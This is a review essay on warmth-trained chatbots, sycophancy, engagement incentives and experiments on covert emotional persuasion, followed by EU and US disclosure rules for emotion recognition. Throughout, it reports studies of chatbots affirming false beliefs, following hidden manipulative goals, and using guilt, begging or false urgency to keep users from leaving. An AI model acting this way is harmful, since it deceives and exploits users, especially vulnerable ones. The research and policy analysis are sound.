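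Training meant only to give a model a friendlier tone can also make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

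They then compared each warm model with its original on questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The abstract cites a rise of 10 to 30 points, so someone who reads only the abstract may overestimate the typical effect.

The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings to some questions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed deference to the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

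Another test added a false belief to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. A warm model may therefore be less likely to correct a sad user who has misunderstood her medication.

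To check whether any retraining would have caused the same increase in errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

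The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Using a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm produced a similar but weaker and less consistent trade-off. A deployer who asks only for a caring tone might therefore also get somewhat more agreement with false beliefs.

It isn't clear that warmth must have this effect. The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, and most warm examples may have taught the models that being kind means agreeing. Cheung and Yang (2026) tested a remedy along these lines in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, so that the model was trained on warmth in conversations with friction.

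They report that this helped in experiments on four models. They focused mainly on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, so the result doesn't show that the remedy also stops models from agreeing with false beliefs. The two projects also had different results on safety. Cheung and Yang found that ordinary warmth training made models easier to jailbreak, but Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

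### Do retention, reputation and policy hold companies back?

A company has reasons not to exploit its users. People may abandon a chatbot that wastes their time, bad publicity can drive others away, and many companies have promised not to maximise screen time. If these pressures are strong enough, drift towards exploitation should correct itself.

Some evidence on retention supports this. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) analysed use of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and found that people who had very long sessions returned for fewer sessions. A company that wanted lasting customers might therefore prefer shorter chats. But this is a correlation, and the people who talked longest may have differed from others in other ways.

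Randomised experiments have found the opposite. In the tests by Irvine and colleagues, conversations grew longer and retention rose by more than 30%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total, who rated sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. People using OpenAI's HH were also more likely to return daily than those using the alternatives. These results cover early use and stated intentions, so they don't show whether people tire of flattery after a year.

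Retention can also depend on the users most at risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who had experienced such spirals. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average as after other messages. After a chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer. The messages may not have caused the extra length, but a system that selects for long conversations could still favour them. In the invented example, replacing minutes with return visits would change nothing if lonely users were also the ones who returned.

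Reputation mattered in the GPT-4o case, since OpenAI reversed the update within days of users' complaints. The complaints came quickly because the flattery was obvious to almost everyone. Harmful responses that only 2% of users receive, and that those users rate highly, would produce far less protest. The reversal was also incomplete. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained of sycophancy in "the last couple of" updates, which included the version the company had restored.

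OpenAI later gave up some of ChatGPT's appeal to make it safer. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less, and some complained that it was cold. But by October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A more useful product could meet that goal without manipulation, but the goal renewed the pressure to make the chatbot appealing.

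Stated policies are easier to check when they include a measure. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI then said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It said it also watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

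That policy would discourage the invented chatbot's extra question if the question only lengthened a chat, but not a reply that brought lonely users back the next day. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won.

OpenAI's more useful promise after withdrawing the update was to block a release over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B test results look good. An auditor can test such a promise by asking for the release records and looking for a version that users preferred but the company held back.

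## Measuring what emotional influence does to people

Tests with simulated users can show what a chatbot learns to do, but only experiments with people can show whether that behavior influences them. The worry about covert emotional adaptation combines two claims. The first is that a chatbot with a hidden goal can change what people believe, choose or feel, and the second is that it can do this better by tracking how they feel at that moment. Researchers have tested the first claim fairly well but the second mostly by proxy, using personality profiles, demographic data or emotional messages that don't depend on the user's mood.

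### Hidden incentives and beliefs

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 adults in the US and UK to discuss an everyday problem with GPT-4o, such as a purchase or a difficult relationship. The study is known as PUPPET, after its classification of manipulative tactics. Some participants used a chatbot with a harmful hidden incentive, such as making them emotionally reliant on it or steering them towards spending. Others used one with a prosocial hidden incentive, such as encouraging them to seek support offline or consider cheaper options. A control group used a chatbot with no hidden incentive. Before and after 5 to 10 exchanges, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100.

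Harmful incentives moved beliefs by about 10 points in the intended direction, while prosocial incentives had no reliable effect. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with many of the prosocial statements, which left little room for agreement to increase. If so, the contrast is partly due to people's initial beliefs and doesn't show that chatbots are naturally better at doing harm.

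The study's main comparison combines the two kinds of incentive and gives an average shift of 5.8 points, against 1.4 for the controls. But the averages for the separate groups imply a combined shift of about 4.2, which also fits the overall average of 3.3 given elsewhere in the paper. If 4.2 is right, the difference from the controls falls to 2.8 points and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result for harmful incentives is much more reliable.

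Individual responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The study relied on people's own ratings right after one short conversation about a fairly mild topic, so it can't show whether anyone acted on the new belief or still held it a week later.

### Hidden goals and choices

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money, such as what to buy, or about emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI assistant and rated them again.

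One assistant tried to help the user. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. A third had the same kind of goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattering charm, guilt and false urgency. The table shows how often people changed their preferred option.

| | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
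| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different figures for harmful financial switches (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal), but the gap is large in both sets.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people switched. It somewhat affected how strongly they rated the options, increasing the assistant's influence in financial decisions and reducing it in emotional ones. A company may therefore be able to get this behaviour by putting a hidden goal in the instructions, without listing any tactics, because the model can work out how to pursue the goal.

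Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful. In financial decisions, 13.2% of those with the hidden-goal assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the tactics. In emotional decisions, the shares were 8.1% and 9.7%. Asking users whether an assistant seemed manipulative would therefore miss much of this influence.

These percentages may not hold for real decisions. Following bad advice has no consequences in a hypothetical choice, so people may have been swayed more easily than they would be with their own money at stake. But Sabour and colleagues also excluded people whose physical or mental health put them at risk of distress, who might be easier to influence. The assistants received no measurement of how participants felt.

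### Emotional pressure at the moment of goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps already on the market responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app and classified the companion's last reply.

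Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure in 37.4% of cases on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used emotional pressure, which shows that companion chatbots can avoid it. The users were simulated and the chats were short, so long-standing users may encounter different rates.

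De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye message. The chatbot either said goodbye politely or used one of five kinds of pressure. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye and reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a 100-point scale.

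| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to leave the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
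| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The abstract reports up to a 14-fold rise in engagement, which sounds more dramatic than 82 extra seconds. The hint worked through curiosity, while anger helped explain why people also sent more messages after the other kinds of pressure. Anger did not explain how long they stayed, probably because many of them sent a quick complaint and left. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Among 250 people who kept writing after one of the manipulative replies, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

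The most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing, did not make people much more likely to say they would abandon the app, but begging and pretending to restrain the user did. Complaints and cancellations may therefore push companies from clumsy pressure towards tactics that users hardly resent. People have some defence, however. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, curiosity kept fewer people talking when they perceived manipulative intent.

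In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a close relationship with the chatbot. But participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they had no real need to leave. The experiments also don't show that an app can keep prolonging every conversation over months of use.

The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues are a proxy for emotion-adaptive influence, because the chatbot responded to a farewell message without estimating how the user felt. A companion that used this tactic only on people who sounded lonely would be closer to the invented chatbot that learned to prolong lonely users' conversations. The experiments did not test whether targeting people this way would make the tactic more effective.

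### Tests of adapting to a feeling as it changes

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing covert adaptation directly. Its 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held, on topics such as education and social media. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the bodily signals, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the signals nor those instructions.

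The researchers didn't reveal the sensing until halfway through. In the first half, participants rated the sensing chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7, compared with 2.33 for the version without sensing. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position 25 times out of 47 with sensing (53%) and 12 times out of 46 without it (26%). The average difference in opinion change was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07).

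This is striking for such a small study, but it doesn't show that reading people's emotions made the chatbot more persuasive. Turning sensing on changed the chatbot's instructions as well as its data, and the new instructions alone may have changed its style. In an average conversation, 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with sensing off. People may find statements more persuasive than questions. Heart rate is also a weak guide to emotion in daily life, and Wei and colleagues did not check whether the chatbot's inferences were right.

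The persuasion experiment had no group whose chatbot received the instruction to use the data but not the data themselves. A preliminary test shows why that comparison matters. Four researchers looked for emotional adaptation in the chatbot's replies. They saw it in 99.6% of judgements when the chatbot had both the data and the instruction, in 15% with the instruction alone and in 3% with the data alone. So the data affected the replies, but only in combination with the instruction. The persuasion experiment also had no group whose chatbot received another person's data, which would have shown whether the data had to be correct.

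A robot that adapted to the emotion in people's words was not clearly more persuasive than one that didn't. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) had a small humanoid robot talk to university students about sleep and caffeine. For one group, software inferred an emotion from each answer, and the robot chose one of eight versions of its next line and changed its eye colour to match. For the other group, the robot followed a neutral script.

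The adaptive robot seemed more empathic and trustworthy, but students' agreement with its advice was not reliably higher. The paper describes a significant increase in agreement with one statement about moderate coffee drinking, but the reported p value of 0.158 is not significant by the usual standard.

The null result doesn't rule out a useful or worrying effect. The researchers recruited 42 students but excluded interviews with technical faults or poor emotion matching, which left 19 people in one group and 15 in the other. Groups that small can reliably reveal only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. The other study was also small, and its positive result has another plausible explanation, so the central claim remains open.

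### Mood in advertising and pricing

Advertisers have data on a much larger scale, though it is mostly observational. Okoshi, Sasaki and colleagues (*NationalMood*, 2020) analysed past records for 100 ads on Yahoo! Japan, which had about 5 billion views and 3 million clicks. They estimated each person's mood from recent web searches. For each of 14 days, they compared people who clicked on an ad with people who saw it but didn't click, and noted which group was more likely, on average, to be in a good mood.

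For six ads, the same mood group was more likely to click on at least 13 of the 14 days. If mood made no difference, fewer than one ad in 100 should show this pattern. People in a good mood were more likely to click on ads with words such as "free" and "deals", while people in a bad mood favoured ads that offered to relieve a complaint.

The other 94 ads showed no pattern this consistent. Even for the six, the pattern may reflect people's interests rather than their mood, because searches reveal both. Someone who has been searching for back pain may click on a painkiller ad because her back hurts. The mood estimates were also doubtful, since the researchers trained the search model partly on labels from a phone-sensor model that had an F1 score of only 0.28 for negative mood. They did not target any ads by mood, so the analysis can't show how many extra clicks such targeting would produce.

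In laboratory experiments, researchers avoid the problem of interests by creating the mood themselves. Gorn, Pham and Sin used music to put people in a pleasant or unpleasant mood before showing them an ad. Mood affected people's opinion of the ad when its emotional tone was ambiguous, but not when it was clearly positive. Knowing people's moods might therefore help an advertiser with some ads and not others.

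*The Happiness Premium* reports that people in a mildly positive mood bid about 10% more in a laboratory auction than people in a neutral mood, but some experiments on mood and willingness to pay have not found such an effect. None of these experiments tested a shop that infers customers' moods and sets their prices to match. Such a shop would have to infer moods accurately enough to profit, and it could lose customers' trust if they noticed unequal prices.

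An older Facebook experiment, published in 2014, also changed what people saw without first estimating how they felt. For a week in 2012, the company hid some emotional posts from the feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them about the experiment, which became notorious mainly because of the dispute over consent. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own, a difference of about one word in a thousand. This difference is weak evidence of a change in mood, because people can choose different words without feeling different.

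### Voice chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Emotional influence can also change how people feel and whom they spend time with. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more responsive and expressive. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

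After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, the researchers found slightly less loneliness and emotional dependence with either voice than with text. Dependence was lowest with the engaging voice. The differences were about 0.03 points on a 1-to-4 scale for loneliness and 0.11 points on a 1-to-5 scale for dependence.

Adjusting for time spent makes the result harder to interpret. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. If the voice itself encouraged longer use, the adjustment removes part of its effect. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it heavily, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than comparable users of text.

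Across all versions, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so the correlation doesn't prove that longer use caused these outcomes. For example, a week of arguments with a partner could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

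The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because all participants used ChatGPT. Average loneliness fell during the study, but this could have been due to the season. A comparison with some other daily activity would help. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, the comparison group played word games.

Some evidence suggests that an emotionally responsive voice can help the people who seem most at risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which covers the same trial, reports that people with high initial dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. The researchers took those initial measurements after a week of use, and the finding concerns only a subgroup, so it needs to be replicated. Still, it is a reason not to assume that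 a warmer voice always makes people more dependent. De Freitas and colleagues also cite their earlier research, in which AI companions reduced loneliness mainly by making people feel heard.

A larger trial gave more reason for concern. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B steered to be more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and life experience, and showed an interest in building a bond. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

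At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions steered to avoid relationships. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants were more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. They felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations with those versions ended, and this gap, unlike the one in engagement, widened slightly over the month. They also relied on those versions a little more.

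Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, so toning down only the most effusive chatbots could leave much of the problem unsolved. A short product test would also overestimate how much people will like such a chatbot over time.

The trial didn't test emotional adaptation itself, because relationship-seeking was fixed regardless of how a user felt. A companion could be warm to everyone in this way without inferring their emotions, or it could adapt closely to a user's distress while encouraging her to ring a friend.

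### Does tailoring make a persuasive chatbot more persuasive?

Experiments on tailoring suggest that personal data add little once a chatbot is persuasive. In the PUPPET study, some chatbots had a profile with the participant's demographics, values and personality. Chatbots with harmful incentives moved beliefs by 10.4 points with the profile and 9.7 without it. Demographics and personality scores also did not help GPT-4o predict who would change their mind. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.46 without that information and 0.45 with it.

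Kirk and colleagues varied whether the chatbot could use a participant's earlier conversations, and found no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people rated it. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), US parents read vivid climate messages with a family connection. The letters stirred emotions but did not increase action on climate change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly varied whether models used participants' personal data, and Wei and colleagues list it among large studies in which such targeting added little to a strong general prompt.

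A persuasive chatbot can have a large effect without any of this. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared ways of promoting randomly chosen products, which made up a fifth of those on display. When a search page only placed them prominently, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot actively promoted them, 55.5% did, even though they were labelled as sponsored.

Wei and colleagues cite contrary evidence from experiments in which messages matched to people's personality or values outperformed generic ones, and in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had basic facts about its opponent. PUPPET's 95% confidence interval for the effect of the profile is also wide, at roughly −4 to +5 points, so tailoring could increase the effect of a harmful incentive by half without the study detecting it.

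Momentary emotion may also work differently from a profile. A system can use a profile to choose an argument and a change in mood to decide when to make it, as with the bank's timed insurance offer. The farewell experiments show that a well-chosen message can work as someone leaves, but De Freitas and colleagues didn't test the same messages earlier in the conversation, so it isn't clear how much the timing contributed.

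The evidence so far is fairly strong that tailoring to personality and demographic data adds little, but tailoring to emotion is largely untested. Neither point should reassure an auditor about a product with a hidden incentive, since the untailored versions in these experiments were already influential.

### Small effects and a billion users

A small average effect could still matter for a product with a billion users. If it changed one person's decision in every hundred, it would change ten million decisions. Shen and colleagues make a similar argument about their own modest average effect.

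The best evidence on long-term covert persuasion suggests that its effect in ordinary use can be very small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) enrolled 3,160 US voters in a field experiment with a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

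This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The main obstacle was that the topic seldom came up. Only 60% of the covert group had even one conversation that mentioned it, although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. If the whole effect came from those people, it would still average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them.

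Covert persuasion worked better when people had a reason to discuss the subject. In an earlier part of the experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. A version instructed to present social media favourably shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Emotional influence may face fewer obstacles of this kind. A chatbot has to wait for a chance to mention basic income, but people bring their feelings to conversations about almost anything. They also regularly say goodbye, which gives the chatbot a chance to keep them talking. Between 12% and 23% of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined contained a goodbye. The field experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that covert chatbots have large political effects, but a weaker reason to doubt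 that they affect attachment or time spent chatting.

Scaling a small effect up to a billion people also scales up the uncertainty. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion would shift a vote on basic income by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. For a billion people, that interval runs from 16 million moved in the opposite direction to 37 million moved as intended. The total also depends on whether different companies push in the same direction. Rival political messages may partly cancel out, but most companies would like their users to stay longer and spend more.

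The average effect can also be small even when a few people are strongly affected, as in the example of the lonely users. Sabour and colleagues had good ethical reasons to exclude vulnerable people, but trials that do so are the least able to detect these strong effects.

A better experiment would give two groups the same chatbot, with the same goal and instruction to adapt to the user's emotions. The chatbot would receive each user's own emotional signals in one group and signals recorded from someone else in the other. Any difference in beliefs, purchases or time spent would come from responding to the user's actual state. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 people per group, while the closest tests so far had 24 and 34 people.

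## Telling users: what disclosure rules require and what notices achieve

Most people in these experiments didn't notice that a chatbot had a hidden goal, so an obvious remedy is to tell them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that use an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. But organisations don't have to explain why they use the system, and the duty doesn't apply if it infers emotion only from written words.

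### What Article 50(3) requires

Article 50(3) puts the duty to inform users on the deployer. If a bank builds its voice assistant on Google's Gemini, the bank, not Google, has to inform callers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a deployer by its authority over how and why it uses a system, even if it lacks technical control. So the bank probably can't avoid the duty by saying a contractor switched on affective dialog. A British bank with customers only in Britain has no such duty, but one that also offers the assistant to customers in Ireland does.

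The bank must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than their first interaction with it. For a chatbot or voice assistant, this means at least once at the start of each session. The notice can be written, spoken or an icon, but people must be able to notice it, understand it and tell it apart from other information. A line in the terms of use isn't enough. One of the Commission's examples is a pop-up shown before a computer game, stating that the game records the player's face and captures their emotions.

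According to paragraph 105 of the guidelines, the Act requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, but not to give "the reasons for the system's operation". A bank could therefore use the same notice whether it speaks more slowly to frightened callers or waits until they are most frightened to sell them insurance.

A deployer that infers people's emotions has to inform them, whatever it does with the results. A bank that scores recordings of last month's calls for emotion, even just for an internal report, therefore has to inform the callers.

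Data protection law separately requires the bank to disclose why it processes personal data, and the bank can combine the two notices. The European Commission stresses that notice doesn't make an unlawful use lawful. The main exception to the duty is for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

A deployer that fails to inform people risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so the maximum for a start-up with a turnover of €5 million is €150,000. National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty in most cases, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

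The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter because, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out, the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content doesn't cover Article 50(3).

The Commission's documents differ on whether the guidelines are final. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, still calls them a draft, but the Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The July text has the number C(2026) 5054 but no Official Journal number, so anyone who cites paragraph 105 should give the C number and check the paragraph against any later version.

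### Why typing rhythm counts and typed words don't

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike EU data protection law, the Act doesn't require that the data can identify the person, so an anonymous visitor's typing rhythm can count as biometric data.

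The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this definition to typing. Inferring emotion from keystrokes relies on biometric data, but inferring it from typed text doesn't. They give the example of a system that assesses an article's tone, but the same reasoning should apply to a chat message.

The bank has to give notice if its chat estimates a customer's distress from both her words and the timing of her keypresses, but not if it analyses only her words. The table applies the definition to several versions of the bank's service.

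| What the system uses to infer emotion | Notice under Article 50(3)? |
|---|---|
| Typed words | No |
| Typing rhythm | Yes |
| Typed words and typing rhythm | Yes, but the notice need not mention the words |
| The sound of a caller's voice | Yes |
| A transcript of a call, without the sound | Probably not |

This is an odd result, because words seem to reveal much more than rhythm. A bank could therefore escape the duty by dropping rhythm and lose little accuracy. ChatGPT's safety router, as far as it works from typed messages, is also outside Article 50(3).

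The distinction is defensible because people choose their words and expect a chatbot to process them, whereas few people know that software can time their keypresses, and hardly anyone can control their typing rhythm. But people who expect a chatbot to read their message may not expect the bank to calculate a distress score from it and act on the score. Article 50(1) normally requires that a customer using a text-only chat be told that she is talking to an AI system, but not that it is estimating how she feels.

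### Where voice assistants fit

The transparency guidelines refer readers to the guidelines on high-risk AI, which the Commission published as a draft for consultation, for the meaning of "emotion recognition system". The draft's section on emotion recognition doesn't mention voice assistants by name, but it describes a close parallel, a call centre that analyses the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices to measure their satisfaction or decide when to transfer them to a human agent. The draft classifies this as emotion recognition, even if the system never identifies the customer.

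They also say that an AI companion that only exchanges text isn't specifically high-risk, but that one that infers emotion from voice or video calls may be. Article 50(3) could therefore apply to the same companion during calls but not during text chats.

A voice assistant that adapts without producing an emotion label is harder to classify. Detecting a raised voice isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion or intention, so a supplier might argue that its assistant matches the caller's volume and pace without inferring anything about her feelings. It would be hard to avoid the classification just by calling an emotion an attitude, because the draft also counts detecting an "angry attitude" from biometric data as emotion recognition.

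Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its supplier gives it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), authorities would judge that purpose from the supplier's instructions, advertising, terms and technical documents. If a supplier presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promoted it.

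Google describes affective dialog as adapting to the user's "expression", and its earlier documentation mentioned understanding emotional expression, so it is risky for a bank to assume that the feature falls outside the definition. The Act's further duties on high-risk systems don't apply until 2 December 2027, but the duty to inform already applies, including to systems already on the market before August 2026. A bank that turns on affective dialog would do better to add a one-sentence notice at the start of the call than to rely on the missing label.

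### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

US state laws mostly require a different disclosure, that the user is talking to AI. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 laws on chatbots that hold continuing, human-like conversations, all of which require providers to disclose this. By September 2026, three of the laws were in force, in New York, California and Hawaii, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027.

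Some states require reminders during long conversations. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, the required intervals include every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Washington's law also requires providers to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to any user.

A user wouldn't learn from any of this that the chatbot is estimating her mood. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) quotes Washington's definition of a companion chatbot, which includes giving adaptive, human-like responses. Adaptation therefore helps determine whether the law applies, but the main disclosure is still that the chatbot isn't human. The laws also leave out most customer-service chatbots. All except Hawaii's have exceptions for business uses or other narrow functions, so the bank's assistant would probably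 be exempt in most of these states.

All 12 laws also require providers to have a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to help. Several extend this to other harms, such as severe emotional crises, and some require providers to publish the protocol on their websites. Tobey and colleagues don't list a general duty to tell users about this detection during the chat. Protecting people in crisis is a good reason to require detection, but it isn't a reason to leave users uninformed about it. A provider could tell all users at the start that the chatbot looks for signs of crisis and may suggest a helpline.

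For children, states are moving from notices to limits on design. Most of the 12 laws require reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependency when the user is a minor. New York went further. On 28 October 2026, its governor signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. The ban includes chatbots that pretend to be human, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the state attorney general can sue developers and that penalties could include shutting down the chatbot.

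California expanded its own law in September. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that providers must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections designed for minors. The second option could also protect lonely adults, who otherwise get little more from most of these laws than a reminder that the chatbot is AI.

More rules are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It sorts their provisions into 19 categories, including regular disclosures, emotional systems and engagement optimisation. It has no separate category for telling users about emotion inference, though individual bills may require this under another heading.

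### Do notices reduce the influence?

A notice might protect a user by leading her to turn the feature off or to be more sceptical of what the chatbot tells her. Both depend on her seeing the notice, understanding it and acting on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of users see the notice, half of those understand it, and a fifth of those who understand it turn the feature off. Only 6% of all users would then turn it off (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2), because the losses at each step multiply.

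The people who most need the notice may be the least likely to take it in. A woman who has just lost £900 wants to know how to stop the next payment, and she may be too frightened to absorb a sentence about emotion recognition. Her fear could also make an agreeable tone affect her more than it would a calm customer.

The closest experiments give only limited reason to think that notices protect users. In the study of commercial persuasion, more than half of people chose a product that the chatbot promoted, even though it was labelled "sponsored". Labels therefore don't eliminate persuasion, but this result can't show how much they reduce it without a comparison to the same conversations with no label. A "sponsored" label also doesn't tell people that the chatbot is trying to sell them the product.

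In the eight-week political experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that argued openly for a position was far more persuasive than one that tried to persuade covertly. So people can know a chatbot is arguing for a position and still change their minds. That isn't necessarily a failure, since they may have heard good reasons. The result doesn't show that disclosure makes persuasion stronger, because the covert chatbot had few chances to raise the subject.

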